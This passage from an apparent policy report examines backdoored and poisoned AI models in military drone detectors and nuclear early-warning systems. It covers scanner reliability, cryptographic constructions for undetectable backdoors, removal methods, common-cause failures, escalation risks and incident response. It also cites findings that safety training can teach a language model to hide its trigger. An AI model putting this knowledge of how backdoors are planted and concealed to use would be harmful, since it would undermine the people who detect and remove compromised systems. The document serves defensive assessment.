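and the chance that a cleared model is backdoored is

10 / (10 + 9,405) ≈ 0.1%

A flag from the scanner is a reason to investigate a model, but most flagged models are clean. A model that passes is about a tenth as likely to have a backdoor as an unscanned one, but only if the scanner catches 90% of the backdoors an enemy would use.

An AUC does not directly give a scanner's catch rate and false-alarm rate, but it can be roughly converted by assuming that clean and backdoored models' scores follow two bell curves of the same width. Under that assumption, a scanner needs an AUC of about 0.98 to catch 90% of backdoored models while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. A scanner with ODSCAN's AUC of 0.93 would catch about 67% at the same false-alarm rate. The table adds a hypothetical third scanner that catches only 20%, as might happen with an unfamiliar backdoor.

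| Backdoored models caught, at 5% false alarms | Chance that a flagged model is backdoored | Chance that a cleared model is backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 67% | 12% | 0.35% |
| 20% | 4% | 0.8% |

In the last row, a "clear" result is almost useless because the risk was only 1% before the scan. The ministry would see the same result in all three cases.

If a second scanner with the same 90% and 5% rates also flags the model, and its errors are independent of the first scanner's, the chance of a backdoor rises from 15% to about 77%. Real scanners are unlikely to be fully independent because the same natural weakness can cause errors in several of them, but combining different methods still makes sense. Reese and colleagues found that combining scanners from several teams worked better than combining scanners from one, although the gain did not always carry over to new models.

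### Can a backdoor be undetectable?

Better scanners cannot solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors evade every practical test if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

One way to build a backdoor works on any classifier and hides the backdoor from someone who can only submit inputs and see the answers. The altered model checks each input for a digital signature made with the attacker's private key, similar to the signatures publishers put on software. If it finds one, it gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original model.

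To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to produce a valid signature without the key. The proof assumes that this is infeasible, so finding such an input must be infeasible too. An engineer who can inspect the network could still notice the part that checks signatures.

The other construction hides a backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The proof covers only certain simple models, such as one with random first-layer weights where training adjusts only the later weights. The attacker draws the random weights from a distribution altered to contain a hidden pattern. Distinguishing it from the unaltered distribution would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible and that is related to the lattice problems behind some modern encryption.

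These results rule out a scanner that is guaranteed to find every backdoor. They do not show that ordinary backdoors are hard to find, and the stronger result does not cover deep image networks trained in the usual way. A signature would also be hard to deliver to a drone, because the camera would have to capture an exact string of data from a painted patch. The ministry should therefore not demand certainty from a scan, but it should keep scanning for the cruder backdoors that an attacker is more likely to use.

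A later paper showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues relied on knowing something about the correct answers. In the simplest case, the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of the input, with f(0) = 0. Then, for any random r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

To test an input x, the defender chooses r so that x + r and r each look random, runs the suspect model on those two instead of on x, and subtracts the second output from the first. An attacker's trigger in x is very unlikely to survive in either query. If the model is wrong on a small share ε of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2ε of the time, and repeating with new values of r reduces the error.

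The paper extends this to certain more complicated functions, including polynomials. The method does not apply to the example detector, because nobody knows a simple formula for whether a picture shows a tank. But it does show that a backdoor can sometimes be removed even when it has been proven undetectable.

### Ways to clean a model

TrojAI turned to removal late in the programme. Its score for a repaired backdoored model, called fidelity, combines two fractions:

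fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

A perfect repair scores 1. A repair that cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 90% to 9% but lowers accuracy from 90% to 72% removes 90% of the ASR and keeps 80% of the accuracy, so it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A clean model is scored only on the fraction of accuracy it keeps.

**More clean training.** Ordinary fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor in place, so repair methods use more aggressive training. Selective amnesia, a TrojAI method, first trains the model on clean pictures with random labels to erase both the backdoor and what the model learned about its task. It then retrains the model on the task with a small set of correct labels. Another method uses 5% of the clean training data to train the suspect model to match a teacher model's internal activity. These methods suit a ministry with little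 data, and should take hours or days of computing for a small detector.

Extra training works much better once the investigator has reconstructed the trigger. The contractor can add the trigger to clean pictures, keep the correct labels, and train the model to ignore it. One TrojAI team used reconstructed triggers to remove backdoors from language models, cutting the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

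Some attackers anticipate retraining. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can itself activate a backdoor. Reese and colleagues also cite experiments in which adversarial training, meant to correct a language model's bad behaviour, sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. Specialised methods can remove backdoors more effectively than ordinary safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites one that improved removal, without knowledge of the trigger, by disturbing the model's internal activity during training.

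**Pruning.** Deleting idle neurons and then fine-tuning the model to repair the damage takes little computing but can make the model much less accurate. In TrojAI's test on street-sign classifiers, a simple pruning method reduced the attack success rate to 24%. After pruning, accuracy was 71% on the backdoored models and 51% on the clean ones, so pruning every model as a precaution would seriously reduce accuracy.

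A more elaborate method left the weights unchanged and added a second network, which corrects the model's internal activity on each picture by comparing it with the activity from 300 reference pictures. The attack success rate fell to 7%, with accuracy of 96% on backdoored models and 98% on clean ones. When the reference pictures came from a different setting, the attack success rate was 29%. But the second network was trained on 288 similar street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and running it would add to the drone's computing load.

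Language models were harder to repair. The best entry in TrojAI's language-model contest had an average fidelity of 0.52 across clean and backdoored models. The programme concluded that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is still unsolved.

**Separate models that vote.** Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to guarantee an answer against a limited number of poisoned pictures. They split the training set into groups that do not overlap, train one model on each group, and take the most popular answer. Each poisoned picture belongs to one group, so it can change only one vote. If the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result is safe against about

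r = (n₁ − n₂) / 2

poisoned pictures, rounded down, and sometimes one fewer because of ties. If 40 of 50 models answer "tank" and 7 answer "lorry", 16 poisoned pictures could at worst make the vote 24 to 23, and "tank" would still win. The guarantee holds for any trigger and needs no scanner.

This protection lowers accuracy and makes the system slower or more demanding to run. On CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for half of the test pictures against nine poisoned training pictures. With 50 voters, overall accuracy was about 70%, while a single network trained on all the data usually exceeds 90%. Training takes roughly as much computing as for one model because each voter is trained on only a fiftieth of the data, but using the system takes 50 times as much.

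With 50 voters, the guarantee could cover at most 25 poisoned pictures. Covering the 250 the ministry was planning for would take more than 500 voters, which no small drone could run. The guarantee also fails if the voters share a poisoned base model, since one altered file could then change every vote. The contractor would have to train each voter from scratch or give them base models that outsiders cannot have tampered with.

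The contractor can discard the suspect base model and repeat the fine-tuning on a trusted one, but this would not remove any poisoned overhead images or suggested labels. If a new base model of similar quality is available, accuracy may fall only slightly, and the computing should take days.

Training a new base model as well gives the ministry more control. Training an ordinary image network took about two weeks on a single graphics processor in the mid-2010s and takes much less time now. Collecting a large set of trustworthy pictures is harder, and a model trained only on the ministry's small military dataset would probably be much less accurate. Few ministries could afford either the data or the computing needed to train a large language model.

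| Remedy | Accuracy cost | Computing cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More clean training | Often small, but can be severe at high learning rates | Hours to days for a small detector | May hide or miss the backdoor |
| Pruning | Severe in TrojAI's simple version | Low | Damages clean models too |
| Voting | About 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against over 90% | 50 times as much in use, with 50 voters | Fails if voters share a poisoned base |
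| New base model | Possibly small | Days | Leaves poisoned data and labels in place |
| Everything rebuilt | Depends on how much trusted data exists | Days to weeks for an image model | Slow and expensive data collection |

### Decision sequence for the example detector

The example detector is small and the contractor has all its weights, so the ministry can afford to be cautious. A sensible order of work would be:

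1. Test the exact file from the drone on ordinary pictures, and record the errors for each class. Compare them with those of a second detector built from an unrelated base model and different overhead images. An unexplained drop in one class deserves attention even if the average is good.
2. Add plausible triggers to the same pictures, such as painted markings, printed patches and unusual objects. Look for missed and invented vehicles as well as wrong labels, and measure how often the addition changes the answer.
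3. Run trigger reconstruction on the contractor's full-precision detector, because the method needs gradients that a compressed file may not provide. Then try the patches it finds on the compressed file. Add weight analysis only if someone has a suitable collection of reference models.
4. If a patch works, try it on the second detector and on a real vehicle. If it fools both detectors, a natural weakness is more likely, though the two could still share poisoned data. If it fools only the suspect one, a backdoor becomes more likely but is not proven.
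5. If the suspicion remains, rebuild on a different base model and recheck the suggested labels. With the 90% scanner, the ministry would flag about one detector in 17, mostly clean ones. A few days of computing for each is a reasonable price for a system that may help choose targets.
6. If there is no time to rebuild, train the detector to ignore the reconstructed patch and repeat the first three steps. Until the rebuilt version is ready, require a person to confirm what the detector reports from a source that does not depend on it, and have someone watch the raw video for vehicles it misses.
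7. If the scans find nothing, accept the detector for a stated use and keep the test pictures, scan results and file hash. Repeat the tests whenever the contractor changes the weights, the compression or the image-processing software.

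## Assessing early-warning systems

Early-warning systems need an assessment of their own because officers who receive a faulty missile warning may have only minutes to notice the error, and a mistake could lead to nuclear war. By contrast, a ministry that finds a faulty detection model in its drones can ground them while it rebuilds the model. Much of what an assessor would want to know about early-warning systems is secret.

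### How missile warning works

Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), describe the American warning chain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, which they wrote after a run of false alarms. The equipment has changed since then, but the sequence is much the same:

1. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch, and computers compare it with the signatures of earlier launches.
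2. Ground radars pick up the missile itself some minutes later and track its path.
3. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command, assesses the data and judges whether North America is under threat.
4. The command posts confer about anything ambiguous or threatening. Each further conference brings in more senior people, and the last includes the president.

A missile from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive. One from a submarine may take much less.

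Satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so few natural events cause false alarms in both. Sunlight glinting off a cloud may resemble a missile engine in satellite data, but it gives a radar nothing to track. The US military therefore wants matching detections from two different kinds of sensor, a rule it calls dual phenomenology.

Accounts differ on what the rule governs. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, describe it as a condition for launching a retaliatory strike. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that two independent sensor systems must detect a threat before the warning system raises an alert. The Nautilus Institute, which analysed a US Strategic Command instruction, describes the rule as a way to set the threat level of an event first seen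 from space. In 1980, a satellite detection alone was enough to start the first conference, so one sensor's mistake can probably still prompt people to respond, even if it could not justify a launch.

The second sensor may also be missing. *On the Precipice*, Hays's (2026) study for the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the United States closed its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, leaving it more exposed to missiles from that direction.

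Most warnings turn out to be harmless. Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, about seven a day, and another 147 about detections that might have been a threat. Only four events led to a second-level conference, and none to the last level. A classifier that dismissed harmless detections would save a lot of work, which helps explain the interest in machine learning, but the classifier could also dismiss a real threat.

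### Where machine learning is used, planned or proposed

Computers have sorted warning data since the 1950s. Hays writes that by the 1970s US satellite systems recognised missile heat signatures automatically, and Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) describes today's systems as semi-automated. Much of this automation probably follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Programs of this kind have no training data to poison, although an attacker could still tamper with their code.

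Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. It is unclear whether the software has entered service. Hays reports that the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI for picking out missile paths in cluttered data. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) describes AI that already sorts satellite data in seconds, but this is a vendor's general account and does not name a warning system that uses the AI.

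The Space Force is also replacing the ground software that processes infrared satellite data, under a programme called FORGE. Space Operations Command announced that its missile-warning squadron in Colorado had accepted FORGE's data processing on September 23, 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the next generation of infrared satellites, the first two of which were due to launch in 2026, would use an interim ground system before moving to FORGE. It is unclear whether any of this software uses trained models.

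In September 2026 the Pentagon's innovation unit asked companies for AI that combines radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of missile and space threats. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the unit wants results within five seconds and is aiming for an open-source system. Its alerts would carry confidence scores and could go to an analyst or straight into "automated workflows". Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers also see a key role for AI in command and control for Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield.

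Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the US is already integrating advanced AI into its nuclear command systems. They infer this from Strategic Command's statements about AI and from agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic work with the national laboratories on nuclear questions. Neither the statements nor the agreements put a language model in the warning chain. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command.

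China has built large radars and infrared satellites. Richter and Tom cite several studies by researchers linked to China's armed forces on using machine learning to combine readings from different sensors into a single assessment. The studies show interest in the technique but don't establish what China has fielded. Far less is public about Russia and the other nuclear-armed states.

No nuclear-armed government has published a list of the trained models in its early-warning systems, or of the datasets, base models and libraries used to build them. Outside analysts therefore cannot trace the origins of the models in any of these systems, or tell whether the infrared and radar software share a common source.

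More is known about the intelligence that shapes how officers read a warning. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces prepared to intercept it. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported that the intelligence was false and its author had used AI. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), the account rests on four anonymous sources, and an analyst had misidentified the cargo. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, says the tool was a large language model and the analyst worked for US Special Operations Command.

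The case shows that a language model's mistake can get through an intelligence service and set military forces in motion, and a planted falsehood could do the same. Nobody has suggested that anyone poisoned the model, however, and Biddle's headline overstates the facts, since boarding a ship would still have been several steps from war.

### How a shared component could cause either failure

A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening. Suppose a classifier sorts detections into missiles, aircraft, space debris and sunlight. A backdoor could make it label a missile as debris, in which case a filter may drop the track before anyone sees it, or label debris as a missile and cause a false alarm.

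The fault could come from a base model, a library or a training set, the shared components that the example detector's contractor had to trace.

The two-sensor rule protects against some of these failures better than others. An enemy must defeat every sensor that would otherwise detect an attack to hide it completely, but only one to prevent the sensors from agreeing. If each kind of sensor misses one attack in 10,000, at least one of the two will miss about two in 10,000. In those cases, the officers would have a single unconfirmed detection and less time to decide what it meant.

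A false alarm also requires a trigger in the sensor data, unless the compromised component is code that can fabricate data. An attacker would have to place an object or heat source where the sensors could detect it, or wait for a natural event that resembled the trigger. Such an event could also cause a false alarm when the attacker did not intend one.

Early-warning satellites see many test launches and space launches, so an ordinary fault in recognising these launches should show up. Routine testing would probably miss a backdoor, as it would in the drone detector, and nobody has a recording of a real nuclear attack to test with.

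### What sharing does to the two-sensor rule

Engineers who assess backup equipment in nuclear power stations use a simple model of common-cause failure, and it fits two warning sensors well. Let p be the chance that either sensor system is wrong on a given occasion, and β the share of its errors that come from a cause common to both. Those common errors strike both systems at once with probability βp. Each system also makes errors of its own with probability (1 − β)p, and these coincide only by chance. To a close approximation,

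P(both wrong) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is 0.0001 and the systems share nothing, both are wrong once in 100 million occasions. If 5% of errors have a common cause,

P = 0.05 × 0.0001 + (0.95 × 0.0001)² ≈ 0.000005

or about five in a million, roughly 500 times more.

| Share of errors with a common cause (β) | Chance that both are wrong | Compared with no sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 1 |
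| 0.01% | 2 in 100 million | 2 times |
| 1% | About 1 in a million | 100 times |
| 5% | About 5 in a million | 500 times |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 times |

Even a tiny amount of sharing cancels much of the benefit of a second sensor. Once β exceeds p, common causes account for most joint errors. Better sensors then help less than they would if their errors were independent, because halving p cuts the chance of a coincidental joint error to a quarter but only halves the chance of a common-cause one.

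Both p and β are assumed values. Power-station engineers can estimate β from records of pumps and valves that failed together. No comparable public record exists for warning classifiers, so the table shows how much the answer depends on β but does not estimate β itself.

There is good reason to think a backdoor would produce a small β. An infrared satellite measures how the brightness of a small spot changes, while a radar measures distance, speed and echo strength. A pattern that triggers a backdoor in one kind of data may have no counterpart in the other. The two classifiers may also descend from different base models, since a network trained on everyday photographs is of little use for processing radar tracks.

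The more plausible common causes are components that both systems use even though one senses infrared and the other radar, such as the software library that runs the models or a simulator. Developers have no training data from real attacks, so they must simulate them, and a single simulator could supply both the infrared and the radar data for the same imaginary raid. If someone had altered that simulator to label one kind of missile as harmless, both classifiers could learn the error even though their training data looked entirely different.

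Combining the sensors too early removes the protection even more directly. Richter and Tom warn that when a model merges several readings into one verdict, officers may be unable to tell which sensor detected what. They add that officers under time pressure may trust a merged verdict reported with high confidence instead of waiting for two systems to agree. In the formula, a single merged verdict corresponds to β = 100%. The merged classifier would have to be wrong no more than once in 100 million occasions to match two independent systems that are each wrong once in 10,000.

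Merging data from different kinds of sensors can reduce the effect of noise and keep the system working when one sensor fails. A command can get most of these benefits by showing officers the merged verdict next to a separate one from each kind of sensor.

Extra satellites are a weaker safeguard than they may appear. The programme slides in AFCEA's *Resilient MWT MEO Program Overview* show infrared satellites in two different orbits feeding into FORGE, which in turn feeds strategic warning, regional warning and missile defence. The second set of satellites protects against the loss of the first but not against a fault in the processing they share, so the radars remain the independent check.

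The formula also covers only accidental errors, whereas an attacker chooses when to trigger a failure. Suppose there is a 1% chance that both classifiers carry a working backdoor from a shared component and, if they do, a 10% chance that one attempt would activate both. On the day of the attack, the chance that the backdoor makes both fail is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, which is 200 times the five in a million from the accident model. These numbers are also invented, but they show why a low accident rate is a poor guide to the risk from an attack.

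### What stopped the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's computers showed a mass Soviet attack because someone had mistakenly fed simulated data into the live system. Officers checked the satellite and radar data, which showed no attack, and called off the alert within minutes.

On June 3, 1980, the displays at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, then more. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. Hart and Goldwater trace the fault to one bad chip in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other command posts. The messages normally reported zero missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The error recurred three days later, when NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the cause.

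Officers recognised the June 3 alarm as false because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no sensible pattern of attack, and different command posts saw different numbers.

On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported first one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably involve far more than five missiles. Soviet radars later confirmed that nothing was coming. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently registered on the satellites' sensors as rocket engines.

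A poisoned classifier would have removed some of those clues. In 1979 and 1980 the fault lay after the sensors, so officers could check the sensor data and see no missiles. If a compromised classifier processes the data before anyone sees them, the sensor display will also be wrong. In 1980, data from the satellites and from one type of radar went directly to four command posts, so each could check NORAD's version. If all four instead receive the output of one compromised classifier, they will see the same false missiles, and their agreement will seem to confirm the warning.

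Petrov's doubts about a five-missile attack would still have helped against a clumsy backdoor, but perhaps not against one designed to simulate a plausible raid. The absence of a radar track would have shown that the alarm was false in all three years, if the radar software did not have the same fault.

After a bad chip caused false warnings in 1980, NORAD's engineers added a check that each outgoing message matched the data that went into it. This would catch another bad chip but not a poisoned classifier's wrong verdict, because the message would report that verdict accurately. Another change is more useful against poisoning. Under most conditions, the duty officer at the Strategic Air Command now had to compare NORAD's data with data that came directly from the sensors.

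In 1995, Russian officials had to assess a missile warning with only one kind of evidence. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) describes how Russian radars detected a research rocket whose speed and altitude resembled those of a US Trident missile. The radars lacked the resolution to tell the two apart. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who helped assess it and did not retaliate.

The old false alarms also suggest a way to make crews miss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers on duty in June 1980 could have handled a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data. A backdoor that caused several harmless false alarms might lead crews to discount the next warning, even after engineers had repaired the system.

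### Three paths to escalation

*Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* (Hoffman and Kim, 2023), a brief for the Georgetown centre CSET, sets out three ways AI failures could make a crisis worse. The scenarios are based on reasoning, and the brief does not estimate how likely each is.

When one state interferes with another's AI, the failure can cascade further than intended and cause accidental escalation. For example, a state might poison a public dataset to weaken an enemy's battlefield drones, not knowing that the same dataset was used to train the enemy's software for filtering missile detections. The victim would see its nuclear warning system fail and could easily conclude that a nuclear attack was about to follow. Saltini and colleagues note that many US nuclear command systems also support conventional missions.

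When an insecure or badly trained system gives decision-makers a false picture, they may take a step that seems sensible but provokes the other side. Hoffman and Kim call this inadvertent escalation, because people take the step deliberately without intending its consequences. The Chinese ship is the closest recent example, although US forces stopped short of boarding it. This can happen without an attacker, and officers might never find out whether someone planted the error.

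Leaders who learn that someone has tampered with an AI system may begin to doubt that their forces will work or survive. If war already seems close, they may decide to strike while they still can, which is deliberate escalation. Shared components make this problem worse, because discovering a compromise in one widely used model raises doubts about every system that might descend from it. A government with complete lineage records could quickly show its leaders which systems were unaffected, while one without such records would have to reassure them from memory.

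Searching for backdoors is sensible in peacetime, but an ambiguous scan result during a crisis could do more harm than the backdoor itself. With the 90% scanner described earlier, only about 15% of flagged models would contain a backdoor. Investigators therefore have a strong reason to finish the search before a crisis starts.

### The reassuring case

Several facts make a poisoned public model a less likely threat to nuclear warning than to a drone's detector.

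Early-warning systems run on closed networks. An attacker on the internet cannot send them inputs, see their outputs or push updates to them, so the attacker could not test a planted backdoor.

Early-warning systems also use data collected for that purpose. Governments have recorded missile launches with their own satellites and radars for decades, and public datasets contain little that resembles those recordings. Developers therefore have less reason than the drone contractor did to start with public datasets or base models.

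Much of the software is old. Hays writes that many parts of US nuclear command began as analogue equipment and are only now moving to digital designs. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes nuclear weapons and many of the technologies around them as relatively insulated from technological change.

Finally, people check the machines. According to *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, NORAD's command director contacted sensor sites around the world as soon as a launch report arrived. Hays describes human checks at every critical point in the US system, including rules requiring more than one person to verify an order. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because people evaluated the bad data correctly.

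This argument is strong for the central warning chain as it stands. A backdoor in a public image model probably could not make US satellites and radars both show an attack that was not happening. The argument is weaker for the systems that feed the chain and for those that will replace it.

### Indirect routes

A closed network blocks outside connections, but its operators still bring in software, updates and models, and isolation does not repair a library that was altered beforehand. The Pentagon already runs commercial language models on classified networks, so shared base models are already used in classified work.

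Modernisation will also weaken the protection that old software gives. The open-source system that the innovation unit has requested would let more people inspect the code, but it would also encourage developers to use public libraries, and possibly public base models, in software that reads missile data.

Shared models can influence a product without becoming part of it. Lockheed Martin uses language-model assistants to find timing faults in the software for its new missile interceptor and help generate tests. An interceptor is not a warning sensor, and the company says the work follows strict standards for flight software. But if a similar assistant helped write and test the software for both satellites and radars, and that assistant was compromised, it could introduce the same flaw into both and then fail to test for it. A lineage record that lists only the models inside the finished product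 would not show this connection.

Intelligence is probably the easiest route for a compromise to affect early warning. Officers judge a warning partly by what they already believe about the enemy's intentions, and analysts increasingly form those beliefs with help from language models and image detectors. If the ministry used the example detector to watch an adversary's mobile missile launchers, a backdoor that made it report nonexistent launchers could make an attack seem imminent, and one that made it miss real launchers could make a real warning seem absurd. The two-sensor rule does not apply to intelligence reports, and three reports that agree may all depend on the same model.

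The reliability of human confirmation depends on the information and time people have. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for a warplane, which Hays cites as a warning about compressed decision times. The ship's system had recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported it descending towards them, so people under pressure can make mistakes even with sound data. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that psychology and organisational behaviour will shape AI's effect on nuclear risk more than the technology itself will. If so, assessors may learn more about a warning centre from a drill with bad data than from another scan of its software.

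### What the pledges on human control cover

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should remain in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress declared in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the need for positive human action to carry out a president's order. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the United States would always keep a human "in the loop".

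These pledges concern who decides and do not by themselves govern the data that person uses. A filter could discard a real missile track, or a language model could draft a false report, even if a human kept full authority over every launch. Shaw and colleagues report that the Nuclear Threat Initiative's advisers suggested a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient if new technology makes the information unreliable.

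Cotton's wording is broader than the others because it covers actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as executing it, so it could include warning data. But a commander could meet this requirement by having an officer read the classifier's output, and the officer might not be able to see what the classifier had left out.

Richter and Tom find a similar gap in China. One Chinese expert has cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation, yet most Chinese work on false alarms proposes technical fixes. Richter and Tom suspect that China's armed forces prefer these because political or procedural checks would slow their response. They also acknowledge that outsiders can't tell with confidence whether China requires two kinds of sensor to agree.

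A pledge covering early-warning systems would have to address the data directly. It could, for instance, require that no single trained model can suppress both a satellite detection and the radar track that would confirm it. A foreign inspector could hardly verify this, but a government could apply the rule to its own systems without waiting for a treaty.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor with the right clearances should ask for evidence on each of these points. An assessor who lacks those clearances can still ask whether someone independent of the programme has checked each point.

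- Which steps between the sensor and the commander use trained models, and which follow rules that engineers wrote by hand?
- What do the lineages of the infrared and radar software have in common, including simulators, labelling tools, coding assistants and libraries?
- Can officers see a separate verdict from each kind of sensor, or only a merged one?
- What happens to detections that a classifier rejects? Does anyone review a sample, and how soon?
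- Does at least one command post receive sensor data by a route that avoids the classifier?
- Which directions of attack have only one kind of sensor watching them?
- Have crews practised with a false alarm that looks plausible and identical at every post, and with a real attack that follows a false alarm?
- Which intelligence reports used a language model or image detector, and can an officer quickly reach the original evidence?
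- What value of β did the designers assume, and what did they base it on?
- Can the crew switch off a suspect model and carry on with the older methods, and how long did that take in the last drill?

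## Responding when a shared component is found to be compromised

Suppose a university reports a backdoor in the public image model on which the example detector was built. The detector is already in use on drones, an ally uses a closely related one, and the contractor needs weeks to build a replacement. The ministry has to act on incomplete information.

### The order of work

1. **Confirm the finding.** The ministry saves the suspect file, its hash and the drones' logs before anyone changes them. Two teams on separate machines then try to reproduce the hidden behaviour, both in the public model and in the detector, because fine-tuning may have removed it. Comparing hashes with older copies shows whether someone altered the file after its release.
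2. **Find the descendants.** A good lineage record gives the list in minutes. Without one, the ministry has to ask every supplier, as the Pentagon did in March 2026 when it ordered contractors to report how far they relied on Anthropic's products. The list should include converted files and any labels that a suspect model suggested.
3. **Warn other users.** The publisher, the download site, allies and civilian users need the file's exact hash, its dates and the kind of failure to expect. Recipients also need the trigger to test their own systems, but anyone who has the trigger can attack a system that is still running. The ministry can publish the hash and share the trigger privately.
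4. **Restrict or suspend affected systems.** Confirmation may take days, so some restrictions should start before it is complete. Having an analyst check the raw video costs little if the report turns out to be wrong.
5. **Replace the component,** then rebuild everything that descends from it, including suspect labels.
6. **Retest the rebuilt system** with the known trigger and with ordinary pictures. The ministry should keep the old file offline, since later investigators may need it for comparison.

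### Why correcting the source does not correct trained models

When a library's maintainers fix a fault, a program that uses the library gets the fix with its next update. A trained model has no such connection to its data. If D is a dataset and T the training process, the weights are

Θ = T(D)

If the maintainer of a poisoned dataset replaces it with a clean version, a model already trained on the poisoned data stays the same until someone retrains it on the clean data. Similarly, putting a clean base model on the download site doesn't change a detector that a contractor has already fine-tuned from the poisoned one. The clean base model protects only people who later download it and build on it.

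The contractor can't simply subtract the bad pictures from the weights either. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a poisoned picture at step 100 affects every later step, including those that use only clean pictures. Researchers are working on "unlearning" methods that try to undo such effects without full retraining, but Hershkovitz judges them immature and costly. Retraining from clean material is more dependable. If the system is made of separate models that vote, the contractor needs to retrain only the models whose share of the data included bad pictures.

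### How dataset withdrawals have worked

Maintainers have withdrawn several public datasets over privacy or illegal content. The cases below show how copies persist after the original is withdrawn, though none of them involved poisoning.

DukeMTMC is a dataset of surveillance video that eight cameras recorded on Duke University's campus in 2014, without the consent of the people filmed. It went offline on June 2, 2019, after press coverage. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) reported that the dataset and its derivatives were still free to download and that researchers were still using them in publications.

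Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of faces, from its website in the same month. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) reports that people kept downloading it from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) describes a cleaned and cropped version that a group at Imperial College London offered for a 2019 workshop, together with face-recognition models trained on it. The hashes of the cropped pictures would not match the originals, so an investigator who searched only for the original files would miss this version and the models trained on it.

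Peng and colleagues, cited in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), found that published papers had used DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M hundreds of times after the datasets were withdrawn. Another count found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub still using MS-Celeb-1M. By December 10, 2022, *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four. Use may well have declined, but that search relied on Google and on public projects that named the dataset, so it could not have found a private copy held by a company or an army.

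The reason a keeper gives for withdrawing a dataset probably also affects whether people stop using it. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had retired the MS-Celeb-1M site because the research challenge was over, which gave existing users no reason to stop. A keeper who withdraws a dataset because of poisoning should say so and list the affected versions.

LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion web addresses with captions, was withdrawn in a more orderly way. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included links to suspected child sexual abuse images, and LAION, the German non-profit behind it, took it down. LAION reissued it in August 2024 without 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection groups and the Stanford researchers. People with an old copy could compare it with the new one and delete the same entries, but this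 did not change the weights of image generators already trained on the dataset.

Removing selected entries works only if investigators know which entries are bad. LAION had lists to match against, but a ministry that finds three altered pictures in a sample may have no way to identify the other 247. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) argues that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards because it does little about the underlying problems. With poisoning, closure may also deprive outside investigators of evidence. The keeper should stop general downloads but let investigators work on a preserved copy.

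### How long it took to replace Claude

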